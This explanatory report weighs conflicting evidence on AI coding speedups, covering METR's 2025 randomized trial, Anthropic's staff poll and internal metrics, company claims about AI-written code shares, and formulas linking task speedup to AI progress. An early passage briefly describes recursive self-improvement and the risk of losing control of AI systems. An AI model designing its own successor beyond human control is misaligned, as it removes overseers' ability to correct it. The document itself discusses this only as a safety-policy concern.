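# How much AI coding assistants speed up software and AI research: the conflicting evidence

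## What is disputed, and what "speedup" can mean

AI coding tools use large language models to write and change software on request. The published evidence conflicts on how much they speed up the work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial from early 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, though they believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%. A year later, the AI company Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the overall claim plausible but says the true gain was probably somewhat lower.

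These two results do not directly contradict each other. The tools had changed in between, the people and their work differed, and one result came from timing people while the other came from asking them. The word "speedup" also covers several quantities that can differ by a factor of three or four for the same person on the same day.

How much AI speeds up this work matters more than the effect of most office tools because AI is itself software. If AI helps researchers build better models sooner, and those models then help more, progress could accelerate. In the extreme case, an AI system would design and train its own successor, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic writes that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but that it might raise the risk of people losing control of AI systems.

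Companies have already tied decisions to the measurement. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI's help with research makes models improve twice as fast as they otherwise would. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company said it had met this threshold in a November 10, 2026 amendment to its stock-market prospectus. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the company's July models were already past its early warning threshold. Policymakers who write reporting rules for AI companies need the same measurements, and so far they have had to rely largely on the companies for them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating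 AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that AI companies have supplied most of the public detail about the technology and its risks, and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves on safety.

Much of the outside evidence comes from one organization, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, but they give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which companies meter model use. METR's website lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. METR ran the 2025 trial that measured a slowdown. In the autumn of 2026 it also studied Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks to estimate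 whether the company's progress had accelerated, so its work supplies material to both sides of the dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact anything non-public and that METR could disclose that it had done so. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check part of the case.

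### Tools and kinds of evidence

A coding assistant suggests code to a person, who edits it. A coding agent writes, runs and corrects code itself over many steps, while the person sets the goal and checks the result. Anthropic gives rough dates for its own staff's move from chatbots to agents. From 2023 staff asked chatbots for short snippets and pasted them into a text editor. From 2025 agents wrote and edited whole files, and by mid-2026 agents ran the code themselves and handed hours of work to other agents. The programmers in the 2025 trial were working near the start of this shift and mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an early agent.

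If a company's programmers who use AI finish more work, they may be better programmers, or they may save AI for the easy jobs. A randomized trial deals with both possibilities by assigning AI use at random. In the 2025 trial, each programmer listed real tasks from their own project and forecast how long each would take. Only then was it decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Because the programmers defined the tasks beforehand, AI could change how long a task took but not what counted as a task. By contrast, the amount of code or the number of pull requests (packages of changes that programmers submit for review) can rise without any more work getting done. Becker and colleagues point out that AI may write wordier code that does the same thing, and that programmers may split one job into several pull requests.

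Trials have their own weakness, which grows as the tools improve. Programmers who expect a lot from AI may refuse to join a study that makes them work without it, or may hold back the tasks they would least like to do by hand. The study then misses the people and tasks that would benefit most from AI. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises when what is missing from a study differs from what is in it, and METR (2026) encountered it in a second trial. Trials are also expensive, and more so as the gap between working with and without AI widens.

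Surveys are inexpensive, and a company can run one among its own staff in a week, but their questions are hard to answer accurately. To say how much AI helped last month, a person has to imagine the same month without it. METR, which ran such a survey in early 2026, considers this difficulty the method's most severe problem.

Usage records, such as logs of people's sessions with an agent, cover far more work than any trial. But people use AI where they expect it to help, so the logs overrepresent tasks with large time savings. After estimating time savings from its own staff's logs, METR (2026) warned that people who do tasks ten times faster with AI are probably not creating ten times as much value. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing models, are easy to repeat and compare. But they favor work that a computer can easily grade, and their scores often overstate how well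 a model performs in ordinary use.

### From a faster task to faster AI progress

Some studies report a change in time and others a multiplier, and the two are easy to confuse. Becker and colleagues divide the average time with AI by the average time without it and subtract one, which gives the 19% increase. The speedup is the inverse of that ratio, so a task that takes 19% more time has a speedup of 1/1.19, or 0.84x. The programmers believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, which would be a speedup of 1/0.80, or 1.25x. The perception gap is the difference between that 1.25x and the 0.84x the trial measured. The two scales are similar for small changes but diverge quickly for larger ones. Taking 50% less time is a 2x speedup, 80% less is 5x and 90% less is 10x.

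A multiplier can describe anything from one task to the whole field, so it still needs a label. The table defines the main quantities and gives an example value for each, using an invented engineer and the AI company that employs her.

| Quantity | Meaning | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Task speedup | How many times faster a person finishes a given task with AI than without | 5x |
| Coding uplift | How many times more code of equal worth a person produces per hour of coding with AI | 5x |
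| Value uplift | How many times more valuable a person's total work is with AI, allowing for changes in which tasks they choose | 2.24x |
| Researcher uplift | The factor by which all of a researcher's work would have to go faster, without AI, to be as useful as having AI | 2x (whole staff) |
| Research speedup | How many times faster AI research advances, given that it needs computing power as well as labor | 1.46x |
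| Pace of AI progress | How fast models improve overall, from better methods and from larger training runs together | 1.31x |

The first half of the example adapts one by METR (2026). The engineer works ten hours a day, half of them on design documents and half on pull requests. Without AI, a document takes her one hour and a pull request takes five, so she finishes five documents and one pull request a day. A coding agent then cuts the time for a pull request to one hour but does not speed up the documents.

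If she stuck to her old list, she would finish in six hours instead of ten, which is 1.67x faster. The speedup is no larger because the documents take as long as before. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. But she still works ten hours, split evenly between documents and pull requests, and now finishes five of each. Doing that new list by hand would have taken thirty hours, so she could also truthfully say that AI makes her 3x faster.

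The first figure understates her value uplift because it leaves out what she gains by doing more of the work that AI has made faster. The second overstates it because it counts four extra pull requests at five hours each, though she never thought they were worth five hours. Calculating a figure in between requires an assumption about what the work is worth. For illustration, METR assumes that value is the square root of documents times pull requests, so each further pull request adds less if the number of documents stays the same. Her day's work was worth √(5 × 1), or about 2.24, and is now worth √(5 × 5), or 5, which is a value uplift of 2.24x. METR argues that value uplift will generally fall between the other two figures, as long as people divide their time sensibly and judge correctly where AI helps them. The 2025 trial gives some reason to doubt that people judge this correctly.

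The gap widens when AI makes a task almost effortless. METR's staff use the term "Cadillac tasks" for luxuries that people take on only because AI has made them easy. A typical example is an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data, which would take a long time to build by hand and which the project doesn't need. Someone who spends an afternoon on such tasks with an agent can sincerely report an enormous speedup but get little more useful work done that week.

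Her coding uplift is 5x if the new code is as good as the old. Her output of code has also risen fivefold, but only because she still spends five hours a day on it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, stresses that the two numbers differ once people move hours into or out of coding. Companies often publish another number, the AI-written code share, which is the fraction of new code that they attribute to AI. If the agent wrote every line of the engineer's code, the share would be 100%, but her value uplift would still be 2.24x. The share also depends on which code is counted. Anthropic's own figure covers lines merged into its production code, while a higher one from its leadership includes scripts and experimental code.

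Researcher uplift is defined by a thought experiment in which everyone at a company loses AI but can do everything faster, including meetings and thinking. The uplift is the speedup that the company would value as much as having AI. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety research group Redwood Research, calls this "serial labor acceleration". Greenblatt thinks that hiring that many times more people would be worth much less. For the engineer alone, the uplift is again 2.24x, because under METR's rule someone who does everything 2.24 times faster produces 2.24 times the value. Her colleagues may gain less, especially those who mostly choose experiments and interpret results. This example assumes 2x for the whole research staff.

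Research does not then go twice as fast, because experiments run on computer chips and the company has no more chips than before. People who work at double speed spend more of their time waiting for results. Redwood Research's rough formula for this is

research speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2x gives 2^0.55, or 1.46x.

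The last step accounts for larger training runs on more chips, which also improve models. In this example, those runs keep growing at the old rate however fast the researchers work. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of progress to better methods and one third to larger training runs, which gives 2/3 × 1.46 + 1/3, or 1.31x. So in this example, a fivefold speedup on pull requests speeds up AI progress by about 31%. The constants are guesses. Greenblatt considers exponents on labor from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which gives final figures from 1.15x to 1.42x.

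People who look at the evidence read it in three main ways, which can partly be true together because they often concern different rows of the table. The first is that the gains are small, and smaller than programmers feel they are. The second is that AI has already made AI research much faster. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) holds this view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and thinks the speedup should have surprised nobody. The third is that programmers produce code faster, but finished work does not arrive much sooner, because code still has to go through review, testing and decisions by people who have not sped up.

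## The case that the speedup is small and mostly felt

The sceptical reading rests mainly on the trial METR ran between February and June 2025. METR wanted to find out how close AI was to doing the job of a research engineer at an AI company. Gary Marcus's *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think* (2025) quotes a METR email saying that people often suggest asking staff at such companies how much AI speeds them up. METR instead timed programmers at their own work. It also asked them how much time they thought AI had saved, so it could compare their answers with the measured times.

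### How METR ran the trial

Becker and colleagues looked for programmers who knew their code extremely well, recruiting through professional contacts, online forums and the GitHub profiles of active contributors. The 16 participants typically had more than ten years of experience. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and GHC, the main compiler for the Haskell language. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

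The tasks were bug fixes, new features and similar work that the programmers already wanted to do, split into pieces of two hours or less where possible. A simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. Programmers could use any AI tool, or none, on 136 tasks and could not use generative AI on the other 110.

METR gave the programmers Cursor subscriptions and used a half-hour call to check that each could prompt Cursor's agent, accept a change and undo one. Most used it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models at the time. About 93% had used chatbots or similar tools before, but only 44% had used Cursor.

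The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long they had actively worked on each task, including any time spent on changes the reviewer asked for after they submitted the code. Without that later time, AI could have looked fast by producing careless code that needed fixing. Self-reported times can be wrong, but when Becker and colleagues used the length of the screen recordings instead, they got almost the same slowdown for the same tasks (25% against 24%).

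A commenter on *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a post by the participant Ruben Bloom, objected that hourly pay rewards people for working slowly. Becker and colleagues had considered a bonus for each finished task, but feared that programmers would split up their tasks or lower their standards to earn it. The rate was the same with and without AI, so hourly pay could explain the slowdown only if people stalled more on the AI tasks.

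To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation to the 246 tasks:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the programmer could use it and 0 if not. The forecast is the programmer's own estimate, made before the coin flip, of how long the task would take by hand, and is used as a measure of difficulty. Because the equation uses logarithms, β measures a proportional change, and long tasks don't dominate the estimate. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so the reported 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.174. Comparing average times without adjusting for difficulty gives a larger increase, 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be somewhat bigger, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the others.

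### Everyone expected the opposite

Becker and colleagues also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered to pay them for accuracy. The experts knew the design of the trial and how much experience the programmers had with AI, but their forecasts were further off than the programmers' own.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | about 1.6x |
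| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | about 1.6x |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 1.32x |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84x |

METR gives a confidence interval of +2% to +39% for the measured change in task time, or a speedup between 0.98x and 0.72x. An alternative calculation that resamples the programmers as well as their tasks gives a somewhat wider interval. About three quarters of the 16 programmers were slower with AI, but with so few people and a lower bound close to no effect, the evidence that AI slowed them is not overwhelming. The evidence that they overestimated AI's benefit is much stronger, because even a 2% increase in time is far from the 20% saving they believed in.

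The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They also had some sense of where AI would help. On the tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time, Becker and colleagues found no slowdown, though no large saving either. But the programmers misjudged how much AI helped overall, and using the tools lowered their estimate of the time saved only from 24% to 20%.

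The question the developers answered at the end was hard because it asked for a single number covering all their AI tasks, and nobody had done the same task with and without AI. Domenic Denicola, one of the 16, writes in an essay on domenic.me that he expected one AI task, a performance fix, to take 30 minutes, and it took 4 hours and 7 minutes. Another, writing many tests, took 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of an hour. He wondered whether these tasks might have taken even longer without AI. But he had misjudged tasks in both directions, with and without AI, so he decided to trust the average over many tasks rather than his guesses about individual ones.

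### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues had people label screen recordings of the programmers' work in steps of about ten seconds. On the 74 tasks with usable recordings, programmers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, reviewing it, and doing nothing visible on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

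The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. A rejected change still takes time, because the programmer has to write the prompt, wait and read the result. One programmer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he threw the code away and did the job by hand. Accepted changes needed work too. All the programmers said they had to modify AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

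Denicola's essay describes what this was like in one project. He is the only active maintainer of jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. Over about a month of weekends, he spent 31.25 hours on 19 tasks, nine of them with AI. Cursor's agent kept ignoring the project's conventions for tests, even with many examples in neighboring folders. After refining his prompt, he could get three or four good tests in a row before the output went wrong and he had to restart the session. Models were also worse than he expected at turning web standards into code, even though the standards are already close to code. They tended to reproduce old or wrong versions from their training data. When he asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to add support for a newer kind of style rule, it kept including a numeric constant that isn't in the standard, with an invented value of 16.

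Denicola also explains why the work felt faster than it was. Getting the agent to do repetitive jobs with as little help as possible became a game, which he enjoyed more than writing similar tests by hand. On the tasks without AI, he simply wrote code he knew well. The screen recording kept him from getting distracted.

### Which explanations hold up

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found support for five. They warn that the trial was too small to test each one with statistical confidence, so these explanations are more speculative than the main result.

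Three of the five reasons for the slowdown concern the setting. The programmers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complex, and the programmers reported that AI did worse in such code. They also relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. One explained that the model had no information about an odd case of backward compatibility that required him to keep a particular line. The fourth reason is that the AI's output was unreliable. The fifth is that the programmers were too optimistic about AI, which helps explain why the slowdown lasted. They could stop using AI at any time, so if they had noticed that it was slowing them down, they should have stopped, bringing the effect back to about zero.

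The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) reports that Quentin Anthony, one of the minority who got faster, cut his time by 38% with AI. He gives a similar explanation, that programmers treat models as a "magic bullet" and keep trying because the answer always seems close. He recommends setting a firm limit on the time spent with a model.

The evidence was mixed or missing for ten explanations. Some programmers said the experiment had led them to use AI more than they should. People who depend heavily on AI may have stayed away from the trial. The programmers may also have done more within each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time, though that difference could be chance, and those who said their tasks had grown showed less slowdown than the others. They may also have accepted slower work because it was less tiring.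 After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests they got some benefit from it.

Becker and colleagues found evidence against the remaining six explanations, which were mostly worries about the trial itself. The slowdown remained among programmers who used a similar editor whether AI was allowed or forbidden, and among those who finished every task assigned to them. Other statistical methods gave similar results. The researchers checked 54 recordings of tasks where AI was forbidden and found that programmers had used it in only 3. The models were also current at the time.

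Critics have most often blamed inexperience. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, suggested that most participants in the trial were at the start of a steep learning curve. Nate Rush, a coauthor of the paper, replied that some earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more experience. He added that very skilled users might still gain from habits that take hundreds of hours to learn, and that the trial offers little evidence about them. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours with Cursor. The only participant then thought to have more than 50 hours worked faster with AI, which Willison took as support for his view. But a second participant later told METR that he had misreported his experience and had started with over 100 hours. He had been slower with AI, and including him changes the estimated time saving for experienced users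 from about 25% to roughly zero.

### From one trial to a general doubt

Sceptics rely more on the gap between perceived and measured speed than on the slowdown itself. These programmers were skilled, knew the code and had just done the work, yet they got even the direction of the effect wrong. Someone who reports a speedup from memory has no better basis for the estimate. Much of the favorable evidence consists of such reports, and companies that sell the tools publish a good deal of it. The sceptics therefore conclude that claims of large gains need confirmation from someone who has timed the work and doesn't sell the tools.

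In *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025), the programmer Mike Judge calls the trial's participants "unreliable narrators of their own productivity". A week before he read about the trial, he had told someone that AI made him about 25% faster. He then began timing his own tasks. According to an excerpt from his essay on jmason.ie, the median task took 21% longer with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and he estimated he would need four more months of data to tell whether AI helped or hurt, though he was confident that it had not doubled his speed.

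The second step needs some qualification, because several studies before 2025 measured programmers' speed or output instead of only asking for their opinions, though sceptics could still fault the tasks, measures or models. Becker and colleagues list trials that timed programmers on artificial tasks and found them 21% and 56% faster with AI. In the 56% case, programmers built a very simple web server, the sort of code that appears many times in models' training data. Other studies looked at real work and found 26% to 55% more output, but measured it in lines of code, saved changes or pull requests. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, adds that many AI studies used older models, while METR tested the best tools then available.

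Their description fits the later company figures better. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) calls METR's trial the first independent randomized one among the studies it covers, and notes that company and self-reported figures moved in the opposite direction from METR's over the same period. For example, an internal Anthropic study reported both a large self-assessed gain and a rise in merged pull requests, which measure volume.

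PJ Hagerty, who leads AI advocacy at IBM, says in IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the promise of higher productivity comes from companies "looking to capitalize on the hype". Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* (2025) says that the administrators who choose tools don't always have productivity in mind. A commercial motive does not make a figure false, but it is a reason to prefer measurements by people without one. METR's trial does well by this standard, since many of its researchers thought that AI was advancing quickly and worried that the world was unprepared, and the result fit poorly with METR's own earlier work on what AI agents could do.

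The trial gives less guidance on how far to discount a reported gain. The programmers believed their speedup was 1.25x, about one and a half times the measured 0.84x. If people who report a 4x gain, like the median respondent in Anthropic's poll, overestimated by the same factor, the true gain would still be about 2.7x. The trial doesn't show that the factor stays the same for other people or tools, and it may well be larger for people who report larger gains. But the perception gap is a better reason to doubt a reported saving of 20% than to dismiss a reported fourfold gain altogether.

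### A strong claim and a weaker one

Some readers concluded from the trial that AI generally slows programmers down. A commenter under Bloom's post wrote that, outside the simplest work, "AI is more likely to slow developers down than speed them up". OSnews' *Vibecoding* drew on Judge's essay to argue that "none of these 'AI' programming tools are making anyone more productive". That goes beyond both Judge's data, which could not separate a modest gain from a modest loss, and the trial, in which some participants were faster with AI. Marcus was more careful, calling the result "a serious blow to generative AI's flagship use case" only if it proved general and other studies could replicate it.

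One of the trial's authors replied in the same comment thread: "We definitely do not claim that AI broadly slows down programmers!" The paper lists several conclusions its evidence does not support. Becker and colleagues do not claim that the 16 programmers are typical, so they do not conclude that AI fails to help most programmers. They think AI could save a lot of time in small new projects and in unfamiliar code. They also leave open the possibility that using the same tools better could have helped these programmers, and that newer models soon would.

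METR expected readers to overgeneralize from the slowdown. In a post about how it presented the finding, it says that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" seemed a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers", because the evidence for it was statistically stronger and METR thought it more likely to hold in other settings. It therefore considered a title about overestimated speedups for the main chart, but chose one about the slowdown, with as much context as would fit. METR was confident that it had measured a real effect in this group, and it worried that if its own researchers were biased toward overestimating AI, playing down the slowdown would mislead people.

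By 2026 METR itself thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, although its follow-up trial gave only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies and found that coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that programmers generally only feel faster.

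Some writers still defend the weaker claim that AI helps, but by less than its users and sellers say. Philipp Dubach, in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, treats the 39-point gap between the programmers' belief and the measured result as the most important number in METR's paper. In an October 2026 update, he accepts that AI produces code faster but argues that this does not guarantee faster delivery. Others mainly object to false precision. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrects posts that presented the follow-up trial as proof of an 18% boost. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, reports that most people he talks to say AI makes development faster, but he warns managers that "there's no objective measure of software development speed", because teams' outputs differ too much in size and difficulty to compare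 by count. He also defines productivity as the value produced for the money spent, which speed alone does not determine. For companies whose reviewers are already overloaded, Dubach sees more value in tools that catch errors and help with review than in tools that write still more code.

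## The case that AI is already speeding up AI research substantially

Most of the case that AI is already speeding up AI research substantially comes from people at AI companies, who rely on what they see at work. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, says in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* that "AI progress is going to speed up in coming years". In *When AI builds itself*, published by the company's Anthropic Institute in June 2026, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro conclude that AI "already makes Anthropic move much faster" than it did before effective AI tools existed. One employee they quote says that people now have the ideas, and models "implement, test and evaluate them" about ten times faster than before.

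Executives elsewhere usually offer a simpler number, the AI-written code share.

### Who says how much code AI writes

The table gives the latest share found for each of five large companies. The companies count different things, and at least one figure may not describe the company's own code.

| Company | Latest share | Who and when | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | over 80% | Anthropic Institute, for May 2026 | Lines merged into production code |
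| OpenAI | about 80% | Greg Brockman, president, spring 2026 | Unclear |
| Google | 75% | Sundar Pichai, chief executive, April 2026 | New code that engineers approved; no counting rule given |
| Microsoft | 20% to 30% | Satya Nadella, chief executive, April 2025 | All code in the repositories of some projects |
| Meta | none, only a target | Reports from spring 2026 | Engineers' use of AI |

Google has repeatedly announced what share of its code is written by AI, and the reported figure has risen. McKenna (2024), in *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*, reported the first figure in October 2024. By the following spring, Pichai was saying over 30%, according to The Express Tribune. In Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026), he put it at 75%, up from 50% the previous fall. But Tech4Gamers' *CEO Of Google Announces That AI Now Generates 75%* (2026) notes that Google's finance chief had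 said about 50% on February 4, eleven weeks earlier. Either the share rose by half in that time or the two executives used different data. In his July remarks to investors, *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), Pichai gave no new share but said a team working on the Chrome browser was on track to finish two years of work in three months.

Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* gives an exact rule for calculating AI's share of code, though for an older tool that completes code as a programmer types. The rule divides the number of characters that programmers accept from AI by the total of accepted and hand-typed characters. AI's share by this rule was 50% in 2024, about twice the share that Pichai announced in October of that year, so he was probably counting something else. An accepted suggestion also counts in full under this rule, even if the programmer later rewrites it.

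Nadella told Meta's Mark Zuckerberg on stage that "maybe 20 to 30 percent" of the code in some projects was "probably all written by software". *Up to 30 percent of some Microsoft code* says it isn't clear how Microsoft measures this. He was describing all the code in those repositories, including code from before AI tools existed, so AI's share of new code could have been higher. TechRadar's *A shockingly high amount of Microsoft code is now written by AI* dropped his hedges and reported the figure as nearly a third of the company's code. In May 2026, Miami Herald's *Microsoft CEO sends a blunt message to IT workers* was still citing "up to 30%", as though Nadella had said it that year.

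Zuckerberg bet in that conversation that AI might do half of development within a year, but he gave no figure for Meta. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Meta was aiming for levels similar to Google's by mid-2026. Meta reportedly wanted 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit, as an internal goal. If all engineers committed equal amounts, Meta could meet that goal with AI involved in only about half of its code (0.65 × 0.75).

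OpenAI's statements are the hardest to interpret. At its 2025 developer conference, chief executive Sam Altman said "Codex users" write almost all of the company's new code, according to *Sam Altman: almost all new code written at OpenAI today*. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and its users may also write code by hand. Brockman gave his 80% figure at an investor event. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) points out that he could have meant that AI writes 80% of the lines or that it plays some part in 80% of the work. JBizNews' *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%* quotes him as saying that agents went from writing 20% of "your code" to 80% in December 2025, which sounds like a remark about programmers in general. In an earlier podcast, he had used the same percentages for the share of typical engineering tasks that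 models could do.

Anthropic gives the clearest rule for counting AI-written code. The share of its code attributed to Claude was in the low single digits before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic considers the current figure conservative because its tracking misses some of the lines Claude wrote, and because other software generated some of the lines not attributed to Claude. The company's leaders say the share is 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

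### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted such numbers earlier than most. On March 10, 2025, he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. The transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), includes qualifications that later retellings often left out. He said programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, how to design it and whether the design was secure. He expected AI to make them more productive while they did this work, but thought it would eventually take over those tasks too.

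Six months later, in September 2025, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He then told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said the figure was true of many teams, but not uniformly.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined Amodei's forecast a little over seven months after he made it, partly by talking to Anthropic employees. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the code the company merged, and about 90% on a minority of teams. The share was probably closer to 90% if one counted every useful script, including those that people ran once and threw away. Redwood Research judged the forecast false on the ordinary meaning of writing code, and guessed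 that it would come true after nine to fifteen months. In May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic's official figure was "more than 80%", so AI's share was growing as Amodei expected, but more slowly.

The forecast was less accurate for the industry as a whole. Fortune (2026) found it largely true of Anthropic, but put AI's share of code at most other businesses at about 20% to 40% in January 2026. In a survey by the software company Sonar, respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that survey and adds that the share for the whole industry remains unmeasured. Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) reports a figure of 47% from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools.

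Even if AI does write 90% of the code, we can't infer much about speed from that share. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive at that level, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. A reader replied that anything below 4x would be surprising, since engineers at a good company remain responsible for the quality of the code they merge. They disagree about whether the extra code is worth having, which the share of AI-written code doesn't measure.

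### What Anthropic measured

*When AI builds itself* covers the quality of Claude's work as well as its share of the code. Anthropic compares Claude's progress to an employee's career. A junior engineer carries out tasks that others specify, a more experienced engineer is given a goal and works out how to reach it, and the most senior people decide which goals to pursue. The evidence that Claude does the work well is strongest at the junior level and weakest at the most senior.

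The best-known figure, lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures quantity over quality, and the median answer in its staff poll was only 4x. Anthropic also says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write.

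The essay gives two different baselines for the eightfold rise in output: 2021 to 2025 in the introduction and 2024 in the main text. Output was already climbing in 2025, so an eightfold rise over an average that included that year would be a bigger increase than one over 2024. The right baseline is probably 2024, because the main text is more specific and matches the essay's description of the chart.

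Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The benefit was large, but it wasn't equivalent to saving four years of salary, because the company would probably never have assigned anyone to the job.

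Anthropic measured how often Claude Code sessions succeed to find out whether Claude can achieve a goal without being told how. Another Claude model reads each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude was given little more than some text and access to the computers. It found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally take two or three days.

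A rise that large is hard to explain by grading errors alone, but the exact rate is less reliable. A Claude model is grading Claude, and the mix of tasks changes over time, which Anthropic says can cause short-term swings. People who trust an agent more may also correct it less because they check it less. Anthropic's evidence on code quality is even weaker. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though they don't all agree.

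The clearest improvement is on a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites the code, runs it and times it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup over the starting code in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

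This test has a fixed goal and an objective score. But according to a footnote, 52x shouldn't be taken as a speedup in real training, because the size of the gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Anthropic thinks the comparisons between models and with a person are more informative, but the comparison with a person is incomplete because the essay doesn't report how far the researcher would get with more time.

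### From running experiments to choosing them

Anthropic also tested a group of Claude agents on research in which nobody had laid out the steps. The agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% means the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

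The agents designed every experiment themselves, which a 2024 coding assistant could not have done. They used about ten times as many hours as two people work in an ordinary week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic reports that the result "didn't transfer cleanly" to models of the size it sells.

The second result concerns judgment. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher working with Claude took a wrong turn. It gave various Claude models only the part of the session before the wrong turn and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, also given the session's outcome, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's step was better. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

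Anthropic says the test is not a like-for-like comparison, because it picked moments where the researcher's choice had room for improvement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports the scores as a comparison with human researchers "at difficult junctures" and leaves out how Anthropic selected the moments. To check whether the judge simply favored AI suggestions, Anthropic ran the test again on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

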